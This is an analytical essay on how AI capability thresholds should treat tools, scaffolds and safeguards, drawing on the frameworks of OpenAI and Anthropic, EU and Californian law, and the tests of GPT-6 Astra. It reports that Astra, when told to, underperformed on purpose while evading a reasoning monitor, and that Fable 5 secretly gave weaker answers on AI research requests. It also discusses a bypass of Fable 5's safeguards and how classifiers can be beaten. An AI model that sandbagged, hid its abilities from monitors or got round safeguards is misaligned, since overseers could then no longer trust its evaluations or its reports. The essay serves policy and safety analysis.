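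The Critical level in biology also has two definitions. One covers a model that someone can connect to "tools and equipment" so that it makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help. That ability belongs to the model and the laboratory equipment together.

The High level in biology depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The novice, rather than the model, uses these baseline tools, so the threshold concerns human uplift. Because the baseline stays fixed at 2021, any help a novice gets from a newer search tool inside an AI product counts towards the threshold.

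A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if its effect on the company's researchers equals that of giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The definition refers to "the model", but researchers use it through coding agents and other software, so any effect on their work comes from the whole system.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is even further from a test of a bare model. According to its policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), AI would meet the threshold by compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic clarified in April that this means overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The two could differ if, for example, researchers worked twice as fast but had to wait for computers to run their experiments.

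### How much effort the tests assume

OpenAI aims to approximate the full capability that the attacker in its threat scenario could get out of a model. It tests at the highest settings, with a version that almost never refuses and the "best presently-available scaffolds". The testing also depends on what access the attacker would have. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, for example, its testers should fine-tune the model, because attackers could too.

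This approach comes close to measuring what someone could obtain with effort. But OpenAI's section on evaluation gives no amount of money, tokens or time, so two teams could follow it and stop at very different points. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound and allows for this uncertainty when it decides whether a model has reached a threshold, but it does not say how large the allowance is.

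Version 2 of Anthropic's policy similarly required testers to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts, and to use models without the safety training that might hide an ability. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in 2024, it found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, but written reasoning alone had more than tripled Codex's score on school word problems.

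Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, testers give a model suitable scaffolds so that the results also reflect systems people are likely to build with it. Google DeepMind is thus forecasting likely use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic started from what an attacker could do. The two approaches give the same result only if attackers have nothing better than what ordinary developers have.

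### When a new tool calls for a new test

OpenAI's framework may call for a new test when there is a new frontier model, an agent that substantially advances what AI can do, or a significant change to how an existing model is deployed. Such changes include allowing customers to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding "significant new features". A change counts only if it could plausibly take the model over a threshold that OpenAI's existing safeguards do not cover.

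It isn't obvious which tools would qualify. Alongside GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental Codex feature that lets the model keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session after its context window fills up. OpenAI planned to make it the default within weeks. A different change to Astra's memory greatly raised its score on ARC-AGI-3, so this feature may be more than a convenience. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, decides unclear cases.

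The framework covers OpenAI's own changes more clearly than changes made by others. An outside developer can publish a much better scaffold without any change to OpenAI's deployment. OpenAI says it watches for new elicitation techniques and repeats its evaluations "as needed", so OpenAI decides when to repeat them.

Anthropic instead used elapsed time to decide when to retest. Version 2 called for a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated, because Anthropic had no better measure of their effect. The interval had been three months in the first version. Anthropic extended it after finishing one round three days late, and explained that a longer interval would avoid rushed and therefore weaker elicitation. But a longer interval also leaves more time for new tools to appear between tests.

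Version 3 introduced Risk Reports, which cover all of Anthropic's deployed models. Version 3.3, from May 2026, changed the rules for when Anthropic updates its account of an individual model's risks between reports.

OpenAI has since added reviews that depend on what a model can access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides development into research in closed environments, use by employees and release to the public. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, so moving a model out of research can give it new tools as well as new users. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether its protections are enough for the model's "capabilities and access".

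### How OpenAI tested Astra for the Critical level

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level in any area.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) restates the threshold without the word "tool-augmented", and both definitions now begin with "the model". But OpenAI summarizes the finding by saying that Astra has these abilities "with the right tools and access", which describes the tests better.

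According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's experts tasked Astra with attacking widely used, well-protected software, including a browser and an operating system kernel. They ran Astra in the standard Codex scaffold at the highest reasoning setting. It had web access, the software's source code and common tools for examining programs, and it could hand work to as many as 64 subagents. The experts supervised the runs for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

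Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which it did after another 12 hours. For the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to find a way for an ordinary user to gain greater control of the machine.

OpenAI gives no results without tools for these two tests, so they don't show how much of the ability came from Codex, the web or the subagents. The Critical threshold doesn't require that information. It depends on whether the model can do these things with tools, and one successful set-up is enough to show that it can. Astra's success in a standard scaffold makes the finding stronger, because an attacker would not need to build a special one.

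The outside evidence is more mixed. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

Irregular ran its tests without public internet access, while OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access. This may partly explain the different results, but the targets also differed, and the two companies may not mean the same thing by "hardened". The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, while OpenAI describes two expert tests in detail. Its framework allows the Safety Advisory Group to weigh all the evidence, so the decision did not depend on a single score.

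OpenAI's benchmark results also depend on how many attempts are counted. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The score combines the progress made in five attempts at each flaw, and one complete success earns full marks for that flaw.

Part of that score may come from memory. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws published after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. Astra's drop from 100% suggests that the older benchmark overstated what it can do with unfamiliar flaws, though the newer flaws may also be harder.

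### Safeguards off for the threshold, on for the release

OpenAI ran the cyber benchmarks and expert tests without the safeguards in its public version. The public version refuses more advanced requests, such as writing code to show that a flaw can be exploited. A customer who repeated the tests with it would therefore get much lower scores, even with the same scaffold and tools.

Those lower scores would not take Astra back below the threshold. OpenAI first decides which level a model has reached with its safeguards off, then whether the safeguards are good enough for release, so a new filter can affect only the second decision.

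The framework was originally stricter about a Critical model and called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that the company was rewriting it. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, strengthened its protections and judged them sufficient for release.

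### How refusals affect the biological thresholds

In biology, OpenAI has to correct for refusals that are part of the model itself. It compares Astra's scores on four tests with each test's warning level, which is usually based on how well human experts did. In the last column, every refusal counts as a correct answer.

| Test | Warning level for High | Astra's score | Refusals counted as correct |
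|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes the warning level on two tests before the correction and on three after it. The additional test is a 60-question test of hands-on knowledge, where Astra's scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. If we leave out the refusals instead of counting them as correct, Astra gets 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the warning level. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra for OpenAI, leaves out refusals this way.

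Counting refusals as correct gives an upper bound on what the model would have scored in the same set-up if it had answered every question. The bound doesn't account for better tools or prompts. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology, and said that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used four tests in which models predicted the results of unpublished experiments. The tools varied by test. In one, Astra had Python and web search and predicted how well variants of a virus shell would assemble. In another, it also had specialist biology models.

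Astra stayed below the warning level on all four tests. On the virus-shell test, it scored 0.528 against a warning level of 0.600. This result is more sensitive to the choice of tools than the cyber finding, because a better scaffold might close the gap of 0.072 but could not overturn Astra's success against the browser. Crossing the warning level on one test would not have been conclusive either, since OpenAI treats these levels as indications and describes them as preliminary.

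OpenAI also ran three of the tests on a version of Astra trained to be helpful without refusing. It scored slightly higher than the standard version on two tests and lower on the third, 0.35 compared with 0.40. Removing refusals does not always raise a score, perhaps because the extra training changes other things, so running both versions guards against underestimating the model's capability.

A low score is also weak evidence of low capability if the model might be holding back. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra got wrong on purpose. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment shows that it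 can hide an ability, but not that it did so in the biology tests.

### Testing weights that anyone can change

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of its two gpt-oss models. A filter on OpenAI's servers could not protect these models, and users could train away their refusals, so OpenAI tried to build the versions a skilled attacker might make.

Its researchers trained the larger model further to increase its dangerous abilities. For biology, they trained it on relevant tasks with a web browser, and for cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges in a coding environment. Even these versions stayed below the High level. They generally did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that had not reached High in either area.

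In this case the threshold applied to modified weights together with tools. OpenAI assumed an attacker with the money and skills for substantial further training, but not one who would train a new model from scratch. The result is still a lower bound for 2025, since users can keep adding new scaffolds to the same weights.

### Anthropic's difficulty with ruling a threshold out

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, then defined as the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

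Anthropic responded by changing what triggers the extra work. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Comparing two models in the same scaffold is easier than deciding whether either could replace a junior researcher when given the best possible scaffold.

Version 3 appeared two weeks later. Its section of recommendations for the whole industry includes a table of capability thresholds and the safety measures each would require. In May, Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to match more closely the danger that Anthropic has in mind, so judgements made before and after the revision may not be fully comparable.

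### Models, systems and computation in EU law

The EU AI Act regulates models and systems separately. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. In these terms, GPT-6 Astra is a model, and Codex running Astra is a system. The Act's extra duties for "systemic risk" fall on the model's provider.

A general-purpose model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model meets this condition if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider can try to show that its model is an exception.

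A tool added after training leaves this number unchanged. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the limit, and then adds a scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of 5. On tasks where that gain holds, the system performs like a model trained with

5 × 8 × 10²⁴ = 4 × 10²⁵

operations, four times the limit, but the presumption does not apply. Training a model to use tools does count, but it may add very little, as it did for Toolformer.

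The European Commission can also place a model in the class when it falls below the limit. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, its benchmark results, its autonomy, its number of users and "the tools it has access to". Tools can therefore bring a model into the class, but the annex does not specify which tools count or how much weight to give them. The phrase could mean the tools in the developer's own product or any tool a customer might connect.

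The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is much more specific. Developers who sign it agree to match the elicitation that realistic attackers could achieve, and to test with scaffolds and tools like those they expect people to use. The Code also treats "affordances", such as access to tools, computing power or other AI systems, as possible sources of risk in their own right. For example, a model that can only write text may pose less danger than the same model connected to a laboratory robot.

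A new tool can also lead to a new assessment under the Code. Developers must update a model's safety report if they have reason to think their case for its safety no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons include further training, additional tools and more computation while the model runs. This comes closest to a rule that a new scaffold requires reassessment, but it still depends on the developer noticing that the change is material.

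Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that builds on someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the original training computation. Writing a scaffold uses no training computation, so a company could greatly improve a model's results this way without taking on the provider's duties for the model. It might still have duties as the provider of a system.

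### State laws that regulate the developer

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The total includes operations the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company with an equally capable model would have fewer duties, even if it gave the model a better scaffold.

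SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it sets no capability threshold itself. A company that defines its threshold for a model with tools is therefore legally required to assess the model with tools. Its duty would be narrower if it defined the threshold for the bare model. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) applies parts of the company's Preparedness Framework to the requirements of California law and the EU Code.

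Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Further training could clearly produce such a version, but it is less clear that a new scaffold around unchanged weights would, because the law describes a modified model, not a modified product.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also regulates large developers and uses the figure of 10²⁶ operations. It takes effect in January 2027.

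## Should a threshold apply to the bare model or to the model plus what it can call?

Companies and legislators have answered this question differently. A threshold could apply to the bare model, to the product as shipped, to the model plus the best tools a specified attacker could get, or to the danger the model adds to what people can already do without it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI companies set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification.

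### One model under four rules

Suppose a rule sets a 50% limit on a suite of hacking tasks, and testers get the following scores. All the numbers are invented.

| Who attempts the tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| The bare model | 20% |
| The product as shipped, with its safeguards on | 45% |
| The model in a scaffold that anyone can download | 60% |
| A person with the same tools and no model | 40% |

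The verdict depends on what the rule covers:

| What the rule covers | Result | Verdict | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 20% | Below the limit | Missing a danger that appears once someone adds tools |
| Shipped product | 45% | Below the limit | Missing what users can do with another scaffold or without the safeguards |
| Model plus obtainable tools | 60% | Above the limit | Restricting a model for an ability that comes mainly from the tools, or that few attackers would reach |
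| Added danger | 60 − 40 = 20 points | Needs a separate limit | Approving a dangerous model because the starting point was already high |

The 50% limit can't be used to judge added danger because it caps the total score, not the increase. This model would exceed a limit of 15 points on the increase, but not one of 25. The example also lacks the most relevant score for added danger, that of a person using both the tools and the model. If that score were 70%, the model would add 30 points.

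### The case for the bare model

A bare-model score doesn't change when the developer updates its product's tools or filters, and the developer can measure it before release. Scores from different companies are fairly easy to compare if testers fix the prompt and the reasoning limit. The closest existing rules are the limits on training computation in EU and Californian law, which have similar advantages.

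Responsibility is also clear, since the developer answers for the weights and whoever builds a scaffold answers for the scaffold. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people treat safety as a property of models largely because it would be convenient if it were one. Companies could then establish that a model was safe enough to release, and everyone would know whom to blame if it wasn't.

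The main weakness of bare-model tests is that many dangerous tasks require tools. A model with no shell or network connection can describe an attack on a computer but can't carry it out, so GPT-6 Astra and a much weaker model would both score zero on a suite of live attacks. Bare-model tests work better for measuring dangerous knowledge, such as the ability to spot an error in a laboratory procedure.

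Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or the place where people use it. This is a good reason to give the model's developer some of the duties, but it doesn't mean the developer should test the model without tools. A law could require the developer to test the model with tools before release and to act on the result. Responsibility would be as clear, and the decision would come as early, as if the developer had tested the model alone.

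### The case for the product as shipped

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that asking whether a model is safe makes sense only in a specified context. A phishing email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, with a link to click. The page behind the link makes the email malicious, and the model never sees that page. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write any emails. Similarly, most questions that someone making a biological weapon would ask are ordinary questions about laboratory work. Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

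If harm depends on context, it makes sense to test the product people use, with its tools and filters. This also gives a developer credit for removing a dangerous tool, and an outside tester can check the result by buying access.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't propose such a threshold, though, and parts of their essay support other rules. They recommend assessing how much risk a model adds to what already exists. They also want red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to build better hacking pipelines to give early warning of what attackers can do with the best models. That is close to testing a model with the best tools an attacker could get. They would give this work to third parties, because a developer that builds a powerful pipeline may discover a danger it can't fix and would then have to admit.

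One objection to a shipped-product rule is that attackers choose their own set-up. A customer with API access to a model can usually put it in a different scaffold, so the product's 45% in the example understates the risk if the same customer can get 60%. The rule would also encourage developers to leave out tools that customers can quickly add themselves.

### The case for the best tools an attacker could get

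This rule accounts for the tools that people keep adding to finished models. Lifland and colleagues want any risk assessment of open, stolen or leaked weights to count these additions. Anterola and colleagues include them in their harm model by multiplying an AI system's expected harm by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for a public API and lower for restricted access. It can be higher than 1 for open weights, because people can copy the system, fine-tune it, remove its safety layers and connect it to autonomous tools.

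The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that nobody can recall open weights. The important test for open models therefore comes before release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights so that it could test the model's safety, because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

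A rule of this kind has to specify an attacker. Anterola and colleagues divide attackers into five tiers, from unskilled people who attack many targets to states. In the invented example, the 60% came from a scaffold that anyone can download, and a state might build one that reaches 75%. "The best available tools" is too vague to test. With a definition such as "the tools a small criminal group could assemble in a month for $10,000", an evaluator knows roughly when to stop. Any such figure is partly arbitrary, and the test still costs much more than running a bare model on a list of questions.

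### The case for counting only added danger

If people with the same tools already succeed at 40% of the tasks without the model, restricting the model will not prevent those successes. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for assessing the danger that open models add to existing technology, or their "marginal risk". It found too little research to determine the marginal risk for cyberattacks or bioweapons.

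*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also generally favours using marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. It says developers should express the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

A difference between two success rates may still miss most of the added danger. In the model of Anterola and colleagues, for each type of attack,

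expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose 100 skilled people each make one attempt a year and 40% succeed, which gives 40 successful attacks. A model then makes the work so easy that 1,000 people try, and 60% succeed. The success rate has risen by half, but the number of successful attacks has risen fifteenfold, to 600.

The human score also depends on who takes the test. If the 40% comes from professionals and a novice with the same tools scores 2%, the model adds 20 points for professionals and perhaps 58 for novices. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper that evaluators need to measure human performance more rigorously and report it more transparently. Under a rule based on added danger, a 10-point error in the human score would shift the result by 10 points.

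The hardest problem is choosing the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world without modern AI from comparisons with the riskiest models already available. Developers are inconsistent about which they use. Suppose a rule allows each new model to raise people's success rate by at most 5 points, and each one raises it by 4. If the baseline moves with each release, ten models in a row are approved while the success rate rises from 40% to 80%. If the baseline is fixed, the second model already exceeds the limit because it is 8 points above the start. *Marginal risk is BS*, a LessWrong post, points out that developers could stay within a limit measured from the previous model by releasing smaller improvements more often, without slowing overall progress.

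*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies' frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to comparisons with competitors. OpenAI's, for example, allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer has released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Williams and colleagues object that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths. They also doubt that a company can accurately judge a competitor's model and safeguards from outside.

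One argument for a moving baseline is that fixed standards could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes. This is a reason to care about competition, but it doesn't reduce the total danger.

### Would any model pass with a strong enough tool?

The main objection to counting tools is that the result could stop depending on the model. If one of the tools is a program that already solves every task, any model that can call it will score close to 100%.

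*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a scaffold can raise a small model's score above that of a larger model with a plain prompt. In the experiment, strong models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to use on four sets of questions about what characters in a story believe or want. The strong models could use 5% of the questions to develop a scaffold, and the researchers tested it on the full sets. GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8% with a plain prompt and 91.2% with the best scaffold. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% with a plain prompt.

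Part of the gain came from moving the reasoning out of the model and into ordinary code. In one set, BigToM, the answer depends on whether a character saw something change, and the builders found that fixed rules could often determine this. Scaffolds written by GPT-5.5 scored 100% on BigToM in all six runs.

A scaffold designed by people almost completely removed the difference between two models:

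| Model | Plain prompt | Human-designed scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.8% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.1% | 94.1% |

A 27-point difference shrank to 0.2 points. Someone who saw only the second column would have no idea which model was stronger.

However, these questions are unusually easy to turn into rules. On another set, MuMA-ToM, the builders nearly always left the reasoning to the model. The scaffolds they wrote for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which already scored 98% there, lowered its score by 2 points on average. The objection is also much weaker for difficult attacks. Anterola and colleagues report a test in which an agent has to complete a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network. With up to 100 million tokens per run, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, and neither ever finished. GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 runs and Claude Mythos Preview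 in 6 of 10. Most of these models failed even though all of them worked as agents with tools.

The objection is therefore right about tools without limits, but a rule can set limits on the tools it counts.

### Which tools should count?

The most direct limit is availability. A tool shouldn't count towards what an attacker can do if the attacker can't get it. But private tools can leak, and Gundlach and colleagues note that the scaffold behind Claude Code did so by accident in March 2026. They think a leaked scaffold would be most dangerous if it worked well with many models, and less so if its developer had tailored it to one.

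An attacker could also have an AI write the scaffold. In the experiment by Qian and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini's score rose by an average of 19 points with scaffolds it wrote itself and by 39 with scaffolds written by GPT-5.5. An attacker might use a strong commercial model to write a harmless-looking scaffold, then put a weaker model without safeguards inside it. The experiment only suggests that this might work, because it tested questions about characters' beliefs, which are very different from hacking. But it does mean that "available tools" should include those an attacker could have a model write.

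Cost is a second limit. Anterola and colleagues propose a fixed budget of 100 million tokens for the network attack, because success rises with the logarithm of the budget and shows no sign of levelling off. A model that fails within the test's budget may succeed with a larger one, so a threshold without a stated budget is more lenient than it looks. Fixing the budget makes the test repeatable but doesn't limit an attacker who has more money. It would be better to base the budget on what the attack is worth. If a criminal expects to earn $1 million from an attack, a test that stops after $1,000 of computation will probably miss attacks the criminal would pay for.

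Some would count only general tools, such as a shell or a browser, and exclude those built for one task. This makes sense for measuring intelligence but less for measuring danger, because a power company should worry about a program made only for breaking into its kind of power station. A better rule would exclude tools fitted to the test's own questions, which evaluators can detect by trying the same scaffold on new tasks. Gundlach and colleagues raise the same concern about the specialist scaffolds in their data.

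A further question is whether the tool does the dangerous work alone. An evaluator can investigate this by replacing the model with a much weaker one that everybody already has:

model's contribution = S(M, T, H) − S(weak model, T, H)

Suppose the tested model scores 60% in a public scaffold. If a weak model scores 15% in the same scaffold, the tested model contributes 45 points. If the weak model scores 55%, the scaffold is the main danger, and restricting the tested model would achieve little.

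Even a tool that does nearly all the technical work may be useless to most people without a model. A novice might get nowhere with a professional hacking program but succeed when a model chooses the settings and interprets the error messages. The evaluator should therefore also test how well the kind of attacker the rule is meant to cover does with the tool alone. If a novice scores 2% with the tool alone and 50% with the tool and the model, the model has made a specialist's program into one a novice can use, and the rule should count that contribution.

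### Do safeguards count as part of the system?

A rule that counts tools because attackers can add them should also count safeguards, but only those that attackers can't remove. Suppose the shipped product in the example scores 45% with its filters and would score 55% without them. The filters keep it below the limit, so the relevant score depends on whether the user can remove them.

| Who uses the model | What they could remove | Relevant score |
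|---|---|---|
| An ordinary customer | Nothing | The product with safeguards |
| A customer who finds a way around the safeguards | Some refusals and filters, until the developer responds | The model without those safeguards, in the customer's own scaffold |
| A thief with the weights | All outside filters, and refusals through further training | The model with the best tools the thief can get |
| Anyone, after an open release | The same as a thief | The model with the best tools anyone can get |

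In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and risky biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking tests. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind Opus 4.7 in capability, so the weaker model may well be the more dangerous one to make public. A threshold on the shipped product would account for this difference in refusals, which a threshold on unguarded capability alone would miss. But it would also count any filters on Z.ai's servers, which people can avoid by running the weights themselves.

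The same issue arises when a developer withholds tools from a model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates safety claims that rest on controls, such as disabling tools or network access, from claims that rest on the model's own inability or refusal. A threshold should treat refusal as a control, because further training can remove it. If a developer says that a model is safe because the product gives it no internet access, that claim depends on how well the developer controls the model.

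In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier. *Grounded* describes it as the company's restricted Mythos model with classifiers that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government seemed to have learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

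Anthropic argued that its safeguards were stronger than those of any earlier model. It also said that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The first argument depends on counting safeguards as part of the system, and the second on measuring the danger the model adds beyond existing AI. The order didn't detail the government's concern, so it's unclear whether either argument addressed it.

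Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the models returned by July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Even 99% may not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would do so is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

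Attempts with the same technique are unlikely to be independent, and a developer can block an account after the first few. But the protection then depends on monitoring as well as the classifier, so a tester who tries each dangerous question once will overestimate how much protection there is.

Safeguards can also mislead outside testers. At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker answers to requests it classified as frontier language model development, without telling the user. Anyone testing the public version's ability to do AI research could have mistaken a low score for the model's limit. Anthropic apologised within two days and promised to make any such weakening visible.

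Anterola and colleagues estimate how well safeguards would have to work for a model that can sometimes complete a whole network attack. Under their central assumptions, the developer would have to reduce dangerous access to about 1.5% of the exposure from a public API to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. They chose these assumptions as illustrations, so the figure is only a rough target. No existing safeguard has been shown to meet it.

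A safeguard on a closed model may also protect people only until open models catch up. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February. Four months can still be valuable if defenders use them to fix the flaws the closed model can find.

### Reporting several scores

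An evaluator could publish the bare, shipped and best-obtainable scores alongside the human comparison. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* makes a similar case for testing models both with and without safeguards, since evaluators need the first test to learn whether the safeguards work and the second to learn what would happen if they failed.

*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes a monitor that scores each model's capability and safety separately. The monitor flags a model when no other model is both more capable and less safe, and most of the flagged models are reasoning models. A combined score would hide the difference between a weak model and a strong one with good safeguards.

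Publishing several scores doesn't settle a threshold decision, though, because the rule still has to say which one counts.

### An early warning and a later decision

One solution is to test the bare model first, which takes less work, and run the full test with tools only if the bare score is high enough. For example, a bare score of 15% or more could trigger the full test, and a score of 50% or more on the full test could trigger the safeguards. The model in the invented example scores 20% bare, so it gets the full test, reaches 60% and needs the safeguards. If the full test required a bare score of 30%, the model would not get it.

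The warning level has to be low enough to catch models that improve a lot with tools. Evaluators could set it below the lowest bare score among earlier models that reached 50% with tools. This fails for tasks a bare model can't attempt, so the early test for hacking should give the model a shell and a simple, fixed scaffold.

Anterola and colleagues instead propose a series of levels, each requiring stronger abilities than the last. The lowest applies when a model completes the simulated network attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed budget and scaffold. A single lucky run is enough to reach this level, because the lower end of the confidence interval they chose is above zero whenever there is at least one success. They had used the interval to prevent this. The number of runs is also part of the threshold, like the budget, because a model with a true success rate of 5%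 would cross this level in about 40% of tests with ten runs and about 79% of tests with thirty.

### Retesting when the tools change

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes "delta evaluation triggers", changes that would automatically require a new test. However, it is hard to notice when somebody else's tool has made an old model more capable.

An evaluator could test each promising new scaffold on the same reference model. If a scaffold raised that model's score by 8 points, the evaluator would retest every model within about 8 points of the threshold, with some allowance because scaffolds help some models more than others. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an automatically improved scaffold that also worked with four families of models. Most of its gains came from tools, memory and other software components, while changing the main prompt alone lowered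 performance. This suggests that evaluators should watch most closely for new tools and forms of memory.

*Harness Engineering* also suggests, as a guiding intuition rather than a finding, that gains from scaffolds level off after the first few important additions. If that's true, most retests will show little change and evaluators can run them less often. Otherwise, evaluators who retest at a fixed interval of six months or a year could miss a large jump.

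Retesting is most useful when someone can act on the result. With open weights, a bad result can only warn defenders.

### Evidence that would favour each rule

A bare-model threshold would be much more attractive if bare scores reliably predicted scores with tools. Researchers could test this by running many models both ways on the same dangerous tasks. If tools always added about 30 points, a bare limit of 20% would be equivalent to a limit of 50% with tools, and much cheaper to test. The evidence from ordinary tasks is discouraging, since one method lowered an OpenAI model's score on school word problems by 18 points but raised its successor's by 19.

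Incident records could support applying the threshold to the product as shipped. If they showed that nearly all harm came from people using ordinary products with the safeguards on, there would be less reason to test elaborate scaffolds. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that developers published too little about misuse to show how well their monitoring worked. Investigators would need to record which model, scaffold and tools an attacker used and how the attacker got past any safeguards.

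The case for counting obtainable tools would be stronger if repeated tests showed old models getting more dangerous as new tools appeared. Evaluators would also need evidence that real attackers adopt such tools, because results from a scaffold that only a research team can operate are little help in predicting what criminals will do.

Only human uplift studies, which compare people using the same tools with and without the model, can show how much danger a model adds. These studies should include both novices and experts. If the model made little difference to either group, that would favour a lenient rule for it, unless it also greatly increased the number of people willing to try.
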